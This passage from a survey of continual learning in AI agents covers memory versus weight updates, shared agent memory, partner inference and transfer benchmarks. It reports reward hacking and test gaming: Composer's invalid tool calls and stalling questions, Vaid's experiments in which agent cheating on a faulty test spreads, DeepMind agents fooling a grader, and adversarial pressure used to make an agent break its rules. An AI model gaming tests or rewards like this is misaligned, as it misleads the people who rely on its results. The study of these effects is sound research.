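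The balance between updating weights and replaying saved records could differ with other models and longer use. The study covers one fairly small model and streams of only 21 to 44 tasks. On the software library, the 75,776-token space for saved records filled after about four tasks when the harness saved failures too. A year of use would produce far more experience than fits, which should favour updating weights or keeping shorter notes. In the database environment, which had the longest stream, GRPO alone was already level with replay. Combining the two also did best in two larger environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, but the researchers ran those tasks in only one order.

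### A case where weight updates won clearly

Fallah and colleagues found almost the opposite. They gave an agent built on Qwen3-8B a set of complex rules, and another model tried over several turns to talk it into breaking them. This attacker adapted as the agent improved. Before any learning, the attacker reduced the share of cases in which the agent followed the rules from 54.3% to 27.2%.

The agent then learned from 100 such scenarios in five batches. On scenarios it had not yet trained on, the agent trained with SDPO followed the rules 61.2% of the time, compared with 28.3% for an agent given earlier examples in its context. At the end, they scored 75.2% and 24.1% across all scenarios, so the examples had not improved the second agent. Two other reinforcement-learning methods reached 49.0% and 43.9%.

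The type of lesson probably explains much of the difference. In the Apple and UC San Diego environments, the agent benefited from knowing where things were and how the tools worked, which it could read in a record. In the adversarial task, it already had the rules but failed to keep following them under pressure. Training can change that habit directly, while an example is more text that the agent may disregard. SDPO did poorly in one study and well in the other, which suggests that no update rule is best everywhere.

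### Agentic Test-Time Training: ignoring the agent's own repetition

An agent can get stuck within a single long task, returning to places it has already searched and repeating actions that failed. To prevent this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, update an adapter every five steps and reset it when the task ends. Their method, Agentic Test-Time Training, trains the model to predict text, as in pre-training, and uses no score. The text is the agent's latest message, the latest response from the environment or a summary of progress.

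Training an agent on its own latest message can make repetition worse. If the agent has opened the same empty drawer five times, its latest message is about opening that drawer, and training on it makes the agent more likely to open the drawer a sixth time. The researchers call this a repeated self-training loop. They found that repetition rose early in failed attempts at a task and stayed high, while in successful attempts the agent kept producing new text.

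Their remedy gives each token a weight in the training loss according to how often it has appeared in the same phrase before:

$$w_j = \max\left(0.05,\; \frac{1}{1 + f_j}\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the highest count, in earlier training text from the same task, of any three-token sequence that contains token $j$. If "open the drawer" has appeared four times, its tokens get a weight of 0.2. If the same message mentions a key for the first time, the new words keep their full weight of 1. A simpler filter that skipped the whole message would lose the key.

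Qwen3.5-9B solved 50.7% of the household tasks in ALFWorld without training, 53.1% when it trained on all its own messages, 53.8% when it skipped repetitive messages and 55.7% with the weighted version. The larger Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8% to 62.7% on 150 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B stayed below 6% on ALFWorld with every method. The researchers conclude that the updates preserve skills the model already has and do not teach it new ones.

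A direct comparison of notes and weights used the same progress summaries for both. Training the model on the summaries raised its success rate from 50.7% to 54.3%, but putting them in the context lowered it to 49.3%. The summaries may have competed for attention with a context that was already long.

The formula detects repetition, but not every mistake is repeated. If the agent writes only once that the key is in the kitchen when it isn't, the training step gives the false statement full weight.

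### Cursor's frequent retraining

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models from use so often that the difference between adaptation and retraining becomes hard to draw. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

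$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The company later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company gathers billions of tokens of user interactions, updates all the model's weights and runs a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits survived in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

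Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work. At first Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers were watching the results, so they were able to fix both problems by changing the reward.

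Every user receives the same new weights. If one developer rejects an edit to a generated file, that rejection is a tiny part of the next update, and the agent will not remember the developer's rule against such edits. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would bring the system closer to adaptation in the sense used here.

### Choosing between notes and weights

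| | Notes and saved attempts | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The next task can use them | The agent needs a training step, and often many attempts |
| Capacity | Limited by the context, or by what the search finds | Uses no context, but new lessons can disturb old ones |
| Cost | The model reads them again on every task | Training needs extra hardware, but later use adds little |
| Inspection | A person can read them | A team can only test how the agent behaves |
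| Undoing | Delete one entry | Return to an earlier copy and lose every later lesson |
| Forgetting | The agent deletes, rewrites or fails to retrieve an entry | An update can weaken skills that have nothing to do with it |

For a single clear correction, such as the rule about generated files, a note is the obvious choice because one sentence is enough and the developer can check it. *vSFT* (2026) uses a hypernetwork, a second network that converts written feedback into changes to the agent's weights. It may eventually narrow the difference in speed between updating weights and writing notes.

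The extra time and hardware these methods need are harder to compare. On ALFWorld, *AdaMEM* (2026), a memory method, took 29% more time than an agent without memory and raised success by 19% in relative terms. Agentic Test-Time Training took 94% more time on the same benchmark (28.3 minutes instead of 14.6 for 140 tasks), and that figure doesn't account for the extra processors. The two teams used different setups, so these numbers allow only a rough comparison.

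*Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compares both routes on accuracy and computing time. It looks for the methods that no other method beats on both measures at once, which form the Pareto frontier. Adaptation helped most when a task required better reasoning with knowledge the model already had, and helped little when the agent had to learn new facts from the feedback.

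*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports more promising results for new facts. It tested Qwen3-8B on facts that changed in Wikipedia from month to month, and GRPO was the most effective method for updating them, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. GRPO needs the right answers to score the model's attempts. If a team already knows that it has retired a script, it can correct the note instead of training the model.

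Agents can forget what they learned earlier whether they update weights or notes. In the same study, a method called GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%. It then lost nearly all of that gain when it revised the instructions for biology questions. ACE, the playbook method that edits entries separately, also lost accuracy at that point. A team could avoid this by keeping a separate file for each subject. Updating weights can also reduce the model's ability to learn new tasks. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, first on maths and then on checking facts across several documents. Its accuracy on the second task fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the remaining 360.

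Their solution was to improve the instructions with GEPA while updating the weights with reinforcement learning. The instructions held the details of each task, so the weights had to change less. After the same maths training, this model learned the fact-checking task almost as well as a fresh model did. In another run, the researchers changed the task every 200 steps. On the second task, predicting what a program would output, reinforcement learning alone improved accuracy from 18.5% to at most 21.1%, while the combination reached 39.8%. These runs used hundreds of training steps on large sets of problems that a program could score, and few deployed agents have such problem sets.

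## Learning from other agents

An agent can also learn from another agent's work. If one developer's coding agent learns from a mistake that a script generates certain files, and records this in a note, a colleague's agent can read the note and avoid the same mistake. Agents that negotiate or work side by side can also learn by watching and responding to each other's moves. Agents can pick up bad habits in both of these ways.

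### How one agent's lesson reaches others

Mahes, a product manager at Anthropic, demonstrated shared memory with a team of agents that respond to computer faults. The agents share notes through a folder and never message each other. An alert starts one agent, which checks processor use, traffic and recent code changes, then writes down what it found. When the same alert starts a different agent a few minutes later, that agent reads the note first, so it doesn't repeat the investigation.

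Reviewing many agents' sessions together can reveal patterns that no single session shows. When Anthropic ran its dreaming process over a week of this team's transcripts, the process found that several agents had started exactly 60 seconds after a spike in processor use elsewhere. It left a note that automatic retries might be making the original fault worse.

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) measured how much faster agents learn when they share experience. Ten agents answered questions that require facts from several documents, and pooled their successful trajectories and the rules drawn from them. After 50 questions each, their success rate was 0.62, which a single agent reached after 500 questions. Both setups used 500 questions in total, so sharing saved time but did not help the agents learn more from each question. Both also repeated the same 50 questions in ten different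 orders, so the results may overstate how well the lessons would work on new questions.

A shared store also fills up with duplicates. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) points out that similar lessons from different users can take up the few places in a search result. Ten agents' versions of the same advice on renaming fields could keep the rule about generated files out of the results. The paper's system, ShareMem, refines each user's experience separately before merging accepted edits into the shared store.

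### When agents write at the same time

Suppose two agents open the same notes file. The first adds the rule about generated files and saves. The second, still working from the copy it opened, then adds a line about the test database and saves the whole file, which deletes the first agent's rule without an error message. *S-Bus* (2026) reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry. In all 20 trials, the last write silently overwrote earlier ones.

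Lorica reports that in the contract task from Anthropic's memory research, the shared table kept only 41 of the 57 required facts, while the rebuilt store with one page per contract kept all 57. But the new pages also quoted the terms word for word, which prevents losses through paraphrase, so the test doesn't show how many of the 16 missing facts were lost to overwriting.

Giving each agent its own area works when the task divides neatly, as contracts do. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that agents often discover what they need to change only while working, so nobody can assign the areas in advance. Running one agent at a time avoids conflicts but is slower than having them work in parallel. A third option is to give each agent its own copy and merge the copies at the end, but changes that make sense separately may not work together.

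Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, describes a check at the moment of writing. Each note has a hash, a short code calculated from its text. An update can include the hash of the version that the agent read, and the store accepts the update only if that hash still matches. With invented hashes, the two agents' edits would go like this:

| Step | First agent | Second agent | Note in the store |
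|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the note, hash 7f | Reads the note, hash 7f | One line |
| 2 | Adds its rule and sends 7f: accepted | | Two lines, new hash c2 |
| 3 | | Adds its line and sends 7f: rejected | Two lines |
| 4 | | Reads again, adds its line and sends c2: accepted | Three lines |

No agent has to wait, and an agent repeats work only after a real conflict. But the check doesn't protect an agent that only reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a fault report, a second reads it and passes along a decision based on it, and the first then revises the report. The second agent never changes the store, so the system has no write to check. This happened in 3 of 100 sessions with GPT-4o. Making agents reserve an entry before they read it is safer, but an agent that can't reserve it has to drop the operation.

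### Who wrote a note and who may use it

Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes reading an agent's reasoning as it worked and seeing a decision attributed to him that he had never made and that was the opposite of what he wanted. An earlier agent had written it into a document under his name. Agents working alone also drop or change the source of a claim, but in a shared store the error reaches more people. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, observes that a wrong fact in shared memory harms the whole team.

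Anthropic's memory stores record which session made each change and keep earlier versions, although the older ones may disappear after 30 days. Such a record could have shown that an agent wrote the decision attributed to Ward, but it does not show whether a note is true. *MAP-Graph* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own system, which uses records of origin to decide what an agent may retrieve and act on.

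Removing duplicates can also hide a contradiction. For example, "A script generates these files" and "A script no longer generates these files" have nearly the same wording. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that its system could remove a new note as a duplicate before a slower process checked whether it contradicted an old one.

Permissions limit how far an error can spread. In Mahes's example, the agents can read the company's standard procedures but write only to a separate store of working notes, so an agent that finds a mistake in the procedures cannot fix it. Privacy is harder to guarantee. *XferAgent* (2026) removes task details before agents share their experience and keeps the original tasks with the agent that did them, but it offers no formal guarantee that private information won't get through.

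### Inferring a partner's strategy from its moves

Agents can also adapt to one another without sharing notes. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does. When the game repeats, a player can respond to earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

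An agent can identify its partner's strategy by asking which strategies would have produced the moves it has seen. If $s$ is a possible strategy and $m_1, \dots, m_t$ are the partner's moves, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid m_1, \dots, m_t) \propto P(s)\prod_{u=1}^{t} P(m_u \mid s, h_{u-1}),$$

where $h_{u-1}$ is the history before round $u$. Suppose the agent considers four strategies equally likely at the start:

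| Round | Agent | Partner | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

As long as the agent cooperates, it can't distinguish tit-for-tat from constant cooperation, so it has to defect once to tell them apart. If it defects in round 3 and cooperates again in round 4, it scores 5 + 0 points against tit-for-tat instead of 3 + 3, and so loses one point by testing. Against a partner that always cooperates, it would learn that it can score 5 points a round by defecting. But the calculation covers only the strategies on the agent's list. A partner that responds to a single defection by defecting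 forever would have made the same four moves as tit-for-tat. The agent would have mistaken it for tit-for-tat and permanently lost its cooperation.

### How well language models adapt to partners

A language model does not need this formula, since it can reason about the history in its context. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had a model play 30 rounds against each of five fixed strategies. The model saw the points and the last ten rounds, but not the name of the game or the opponent's strategy. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the researchers estimated the model's beliefs after each sentence of its reasoning in round 14. Once the model had identified the opponent, its probability of defecting rose sharply, as it had learned to exploit the opponent's cooperation.

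A rising score is weaker evidence of adaptation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) repeated each pairing 20 times, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models' wins and their lead in points both grew with the number of rounds. But a player with a small, fixed advantage would also build a larger lead in a longer game.

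Cooperation can fail even when both partners want the same result. *NestRL* (2026) tested a language-model agent that prepared recipes with a partner. When every partner could make every recipe, the agent succeeded in every trial with partners that did not adapt and in 89% of trials with partners that did. Success fell to 33% when partners differed in what they could make. The agent was good at choosing a recipe for its partner to follow, but poor at working out what the partner could do and adjusting its choice.

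Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found similar weaknesses in much simpler settings. Frontier models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners, largely because they reasoned poorly about what those partners believed. Better predictions alone may not solve this, because an agent can update its belief about a partner and still follow its old plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) therefore treats predicting a partner and acting on the prediction as separate abilities.

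Training can prepare a model to adapt to new partners, as it prepared RMA's robot to adapt to unfamiliar floors. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained models against many different co-players. The models learned to find a good response to a new co-player within an episode, which also led them to cooperate.

A group can end up worse off when each member has a separate agent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that involved a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four of their environments, the group did worse with separate agents than with one agent serving everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Groups ordering food did better when an agent was blocked from ordering until it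 had read its messages.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Single agents can reward hack, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose, and agents can also learn to do it by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six frontier models, fixing the design, sample size and predictions of each experiment in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in every round it played, and 16,129 of these used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

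Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the expected wrong answer. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

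When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The difference came from a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

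Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Comparing the 94% with the 7% for lone agents would exaggerate the cheat's influence, because the sentence about acceptance also encouraged cheating. For a fairer comparison, the table shows the percentage of agents that cheated when only the number of accepted cheats in the record varied.

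| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Every OpenAI model tested and two small open models cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat.

### Why agents copied the cheat

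An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that cheating is allowed and gets an example of code that works. To separate these influences, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the text around it.

| Change to the record or instructions | Model | Cheated before the change | Cheated after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit reverses the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| No sentence about acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 81% |
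| No labels | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 88% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty | gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |
| A note admits that the test is faulty | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| The record is "for information only" | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

Approval clearly mattered, but most gpt-5.6-luna agents copied the cheat even without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test, which no honest program in the record could pass.

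Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, and 82% cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted". A warning that an honest agent left in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

The habit carried over to a new problem when the agent stayed in the same conversation. On the new problem, which had an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the habit. A shared memory that stores whole attempts could pass on more, because it would preserve the cheating code.

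### From one cheater to a network of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, only 12% were cheating after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

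The experiments with planted records are strong evidence that what agents see of others' work changes their behaviour. Vaid decided what each agent saw, and agents with the same model and problem behaved differently when only the record changed. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence, because after the first round the agents' own choices determined who had a cheating neighbour. Seeing honest work fail can also encourage cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

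How often this would happen in real deployments remains uncertain. In these experiments only a cheat could pass the visible tests, whereas most tests in a working repository are correct, so honest code can pass them. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems.

A less controlled case suggests that cheating can spread even where honest work succeeds. According to the technology site tbreak, a group of Google DeepMind's agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library and helped the group clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not stop the cheating. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and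 suggests that letting honest agents reverse an acceptance may also help.

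## How far the learning carries over to new tasks

In Vaid's experiments, an agent's written notes passed on little of its habit of cheating. Useful lessons can also fail to carry over, with a note helping on the task that produced it but not on the next one. A performance gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how similar the test tasks were to the earlier ones.

### A ladder of transfer

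Transfer is improvement on tasks, environments or users other than those the agent learned from. It comes in degrees, which form a rough ladder.

| Test | In the repository | What the agent can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The same task again | Rename `user_name` again, from the same starting point | The exact edits |
| A fresh instance of the task | Rename a different field | The procedure: change the specification, run the script |
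| A new task in the same environment | Speed up a slow page | Where things are and how to run the tests |
| A new environment | Rename a field in another team's repository | The habit of checking whether a file is generated |

Many of the largest gains in earlier sections came from the bottom of this ladder. EvoTest's agents, for example, replayed one text adventure from the same starting point, so a list of winning commands was nearly enough to do well. Meta-TTL ranks higher because its instructions for drawing lessons also raised scores on three games not used in its search, although the agent still had several attempts at each.

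### The same board game, over and over

Practice at a single task does not always help. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it. The models played the same opening segment 10 or 30 times and could keep notes. They were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an experienced human player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

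The agents made the same tactical mistakes throughout. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and lasted fewer than 8 rounds, while a random player takes 3.5 and lasts about 5. The agents also explored too little. There are 32 basic deck types, and the best deck can score twice as much as the worst, but each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice games.

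Poor notes were only part of the problem. Agents given a strategy guide from an experienced player achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Newer models learn from practice. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compares an agent's best score in the last two games of a ten-game run with the best score in two games by an agent that gets no practice and must score immediately. In July 2026, the agents with practice scored the same or worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three.

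A high score can have other causes. Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player in Epoch AI's tests had used it too. The researchers banned the card because it let players avoid most of the fatigue and travel decisions the test was meant to measure.

The harness also affects the results. When the harness summarised GPT-5.5's context at 250,000 tokens instead of when it was nearly full, the model's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. Each effect is about as large as most frontier models' gains from practice. An outside audit found that agents' notes contained unresolved contradictions and were filled with anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to force regular clean-ups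 because it wants to measure whether models organise their notes unprompted.

### Continual-ARC: old puzzles with new inputs

Replaying one game can't show whether an agent has learned a general procedure or only remembers particular moves. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates the two by repeating puzzles with new inputs. StreamBench, a 2024 benchmark, had already tested learning from right-or-wrong feedback, but it presented each question only once, in shuffled order.

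Each Continual-ARC puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One rule, for example, places a copy of the input's pattern wherever the input has a coloured cell. The agent sees an input grid and a label for the puzzle, and must produce the output grid. It can submit an answer, which the program marks only as correct or incorrect, or request a demonstration, which is another pair of grids that follows the rule. It is allowed at most eight wrong answers and eight demonstrations. Each adds one penalty point, so an agent that remembers the rule gets no penalty. An unsolved puzzle gets the full 16 points, so giving up never leads to a lower penalty than asking for help.

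The agent works through 200 instances, eight for each of 25 puzzles. At most four puzzles are active at once, and up to 141 instances can pass before a puzzle comes up again. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it two tests, one with four new instances of each of the 25 puzzles and one with 100 puzzles it has never seen.

During the stream, the benchmark measures the share learned,

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0 - U^*},$$

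where $U$ is the average share of the 16 points that the agent spends and $U_0$ is the same figure for its reset baseline. $U^*$ is what an agent with perfect memory would spend: the reset agent's cost on the first visit to each puzzle and nothing afterwards. A hypothetical puzzle that appears four times shows how this works.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Total | Share of 64 points |
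|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset agent | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 43.75% |
| Agent with memory | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 18.75% |
| Perfect memory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6.25% |

The agent saved 25 of a possible 37.5 percentage points, so $L$ is 0.67. $L$ would be negative if memory made the agent spend more than its reset baseline.

On the two final tests, an ideal agent would spend nothing, so the benchmark reports the share saved,

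$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

If the reset agent uses 40% of its budget on familiar puzzles and the agent with memory uses 10%, $S$ is 0.75. If they use 60% and 57% on unseen puzzles, $S$ is 0.05. The measure can exaggerate tiny differences, since a drop from 2% to 1% gives an $S$ of 0.5, so Lenton and colleagues also report budget use.

### What agents saved on familiar puzzles

The researchers tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, mostly in an agent harness called prime-agent. For comparison, they also ran two simpler systems outside the harness. The first keeps the demonstrations it has bought and replays them for free when a puzzle returns. The second does the same, but also asks the model for a program that solves the puzzle and stores the program if it reproduces the demonstrations. The table gives the share saved on each final test.

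| What the system keeps | Qwen, familiar | Qwen, unseen | GLM, familiar | GLM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| One checked program per puzzle | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| The agent's own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Notes, with expert instructions | 0.03 | about 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Weights trained to imitate GLM | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

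When the models took their own notes, both saved less than the system that simply kept the demonstrations. GLM's saving with its own notes averaged 0.25 over three runs, well below that system's 0.44.

GLM saved a rule for every puzzle, but the harness seldom showed it the right one, the retrieval failure described earlier. The newer GPT-6 Luna failed for a different reason in each of three harnesses. In prime-agent, it never marked a note as available to later sessions. In hermes-agent, its saved skills loaded every time but contained only general advice. In openclaw, it never moved anything into lasting memory.

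Telling GPT-6 Luna to store anything that might be useful raised its savings to 0.42 in prime-agent but made no measurable difference in the other two harnesses. Detailed instructions to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it and reuse it raised savings to between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three. The harnesses could store and reload what the agent needed, but the model did not store the right thing when given their standard prompts or left to decide for itself what might be useful.

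Qwen could not use this advice alone. It also gained nothing measurable from notes GLM wrote for it, even when GLM had the expert instructions. Qwen saved 0.34 with GLM's notes only when both models had the instructions.

With GLM, the researchers varied the order of the puzzles, the gaps between visits and the limits on feedback, but checked programs and expert instructions always beat saved demonstrations, which always beat the agent's own notes. The test favours programs, though, because every puzzle has an exact rule that a program can express and check. The agent also sees the puzzle's label, whereas an agent in an office would have to recognise that an old task has returned. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load during the tests, which may have hurt its performance. Lenton's employer builds agent systems, though none of the three harnesses is its own.

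### Unseen puzzles and several users

Lessons from familiar puzzles could in principle help with new ones. The stream draws from 400 public puzzles that use combinations of 160 basic operations, such as shifting an object or filling a group of cells. These operations also help with the unseen puzzles, so an agent that saved working code for them could reuse it. The tested systems instead saved whole programs, descriptions of single rules or general advice, which explains why notes helped so little with unseen puzzles. Over three runs, GLM's own notes did save about 0.08 on unseen puzzles, but the result depended on which runs of the reset agent served as the baseline.

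Updating the weights worked better. The researchers let Qwen play and asked GLM what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached, including the bad ones. They trained a LoRA adapter to make Qwen's replies more like GLM's. This method, called DAgger, teaches a model to recover from its own mistakes, which it would not learn from a better player's games. On unseen puzzles, the trained model saved 0.29.

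Qwen improved partly by learning to use the harness, prime-agent. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a simple loop without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52 in prime-agent, more than it had solved in the simple loop, so it had also become better at the puzzles themselves.

Qwen learned from GLM, a stronger model that had read expert instructions Qwen never saw, so this result does not show that an agent can train itself to generalise. It would not count as adaptation under the definition used by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which rules out copying a stronger model. Lenton and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and self-distillation without a teacher, but neither worked.

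One system then served two or four users at once, each with 25 different puzzles. The share saved on unseen puzzles rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two, and was 0.39 with four. Adding users gave the shared adapter more varied puzzles, which may have kept it from specialising, but also more training examples, and the runs do not separate these explanations. The benchmark does not measure whether a shared system could reveal one user's information to another, which would matter more in an office than with abstract puzzles.

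### New tasks in a shared environment

Agents more often get a different task in a familiar setting than an exact repeat of an old one. Continual Learning Bench, the source of the definition of gain used throughout, tests this in six areas, including fixing bugs in one codebase, playing poker against an opponent with predictable weaknesses and forecasting furniture sales. In its database task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar set of product reviews. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, but the agent isn't told this. It may run up to 15 queries per question and is rewarded for using fewer. Halfway through, the owner reorganises the database, making some of what the agent has learned wrong.

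Asawa and colleagues compared specialised memory systems with the simplest alternative, keeping the whole history of earlier work in the context. The table shows the gain as a share of the possible improvement, with 95% margins of error.

| Memory | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
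| Notepad written by the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Whole history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Notepad written by the agent | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

The researchers conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory. The history did beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6. It also beat ACE, which cost three times as much as GPT-5.4's history and gained less than half as much. But Mem0, which extracts short facts from past work, did as well as the history with the same model. In late November 2026, Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard for the benchmark even put Mem0 slightly ahead (22.4% against 18.9%) and listed a gain of 15.6% for GPT-5.4's notepad, double the earlier figure. The margins of error are wide, so the whole history is a strong baseline but not a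 clear winner.

It also benefits from the test being short. Each series has between 12 and 120 problems, so most of the record fits in the context window, whereas most of the record from a year of work would not.

Given its whole history, Sonnet 4.6 clearly improved at sales forecasting and monitoring radio signals, but barely improved at poker, fixing bugs or comparing medical studies. In the radio task, each scan revealed transmitters that might be silent during the next. According to Asawa and colleagues, misleading correlations in the medical data hid a pattern that experts considered learnable.

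They also separated gains within a stretch of similar problems from gains on the first problem after the conditions changed. Gains on that first problem are closer to transfer, because the agent has had no feedback yet on the new conditions. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no gain there. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most, although it adapted less well within each stretch. Notes may lose details that would help with the next similar problem but keep general points that still apply after a change.

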